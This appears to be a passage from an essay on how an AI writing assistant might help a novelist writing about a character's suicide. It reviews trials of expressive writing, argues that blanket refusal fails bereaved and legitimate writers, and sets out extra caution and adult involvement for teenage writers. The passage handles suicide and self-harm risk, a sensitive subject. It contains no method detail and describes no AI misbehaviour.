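If the chapter is about the novelist herself, writing it might still be good for her. The closest evidence is on expressive writing, in which people write about painful experiences for about 20 minutes on several days. In *Does Writing About Suicidal Thoughts and Feelings Reduce Them?*, Kovac and Range (2002) randomly assigned 121 students who had screened positive for suicidality to write about traumatic events in one of two ways or about something trivial. Six weeks later, among the 98 who completed the study, the groups did not differ in suicidality or depression.

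A trial with patients at much higher risk had a similar result. Kearns, Straud and colleagues (2025), in *Written Exposure Therapy for Posttraumatic Stress Symptoms and Suicide Risk*, studied 95 suicidal patients on a military psychiatric ward. About half received a writing therapy for trauma and a crisis plan in addition to usual care. Their self-rated trauma symptoms improved more than the other patients', but their suicidal thoughts did not.

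The evidence on expressive writing is mixed. *Employing open/hidden administration in psychotherapy research* notes that it tends to lower people's mood at first and improve their well-being later, while Rude, Lantrip and colleagues (2023), in *Chasing elusive expressive writing effects*, say that the early successes have been hard to repeat. A writer may therefore feel worse right after a difficult scene, so an assistant should check on her before she leaves.

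None of this research tested fiction. *The poetics of vulnerability* explains that expressive writing ignores genre and technique, and that there is no established way to measure the benefits of creative writing. The people in these trials also didn't have a machine to write for them. If writing about pain helps at all, finding the words is probably part of the reason, and a writer doesn't have to find them if an assistant produces the finished chapter. With a writer who seems to be describing herself, the assistant may do better to ask what Peter is thinking on the Tuesday and let her write the answer. But it shouldn't present the exercise as a treatment for suicidal thoughts.

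### Refusing a writer or missing a crisis

An assistant can mistakenly turn away a writer who was never at risk, or keep writing as usual for someone who is about to attempt suicide. The second mistake is worse for the person involved, but the first would happen far more often if assistants refused to write about suicide at all.

Writing about a suicide may ease some people's grief, so refusing to help can deprive them of more than a chapter. Kovac and Range (2000), in *Writing Projects*, asked students who had lost someone to suicide to write about either that loss or something trivial. At follow-up, those who wrote about the loss reported less of the grief specific to suicide, but not less grief in general. A quarter of the students had dropped out by then, so the finding is tentative. But a blanket refusal would turn away people like a bereaved sister writing her own version of Joan.

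If an assistant withholds method detail from everyone, failing to recognise a suicidal writer is less dangerous, because the assistant hasn't given her a method. She still loses a chance of help. With an adult, the assistant can reasonably accept some risk of this to avoid treating every writer as a possible suicide risk. It can ask about her safety when there is a reason to, and otherwise keep to the writing.

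An assistant has more reason to ask about suicidal thoughts sooner when the writer is a minor. Teenagers seem to tolerate the question well. In the review of 18 studies, suicidal thoughts fell nearly twice as much among adolescents as among adults. *Identifying Ethical Issues in Mental Health Research with Minors Adolescents* describes a randomised trial of school screening by Gould and colleagues, in which students who had been asked about suicide were no more likely to report suicidal thoughts than those who hadn't. High-risk students who had been asked were less distressed than those who hadn't.

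A 15-year-old can have a good reason to write about a brother's death, such as a school assignment or the loss of their own brother. An assistant could help with the scene with Joan at the door, the funeral, or the friend who notices something and tells a teacher. It should be more reluctant to write Peter's last hours from his point of view, and it shouldn't write the farewell note or play Peter in a role-play.

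If the writer is a teenager, the assistant should also suggest involving an adult earlier than it would suggest outside help to an adult novelist. It can ask which adult the teenager trusts, since the parents may be part of the trouble, and help them work out what to say first. If the teenager is in immediate danger, they need an adult or the emergency services straight away, even if they would rather keep writing.
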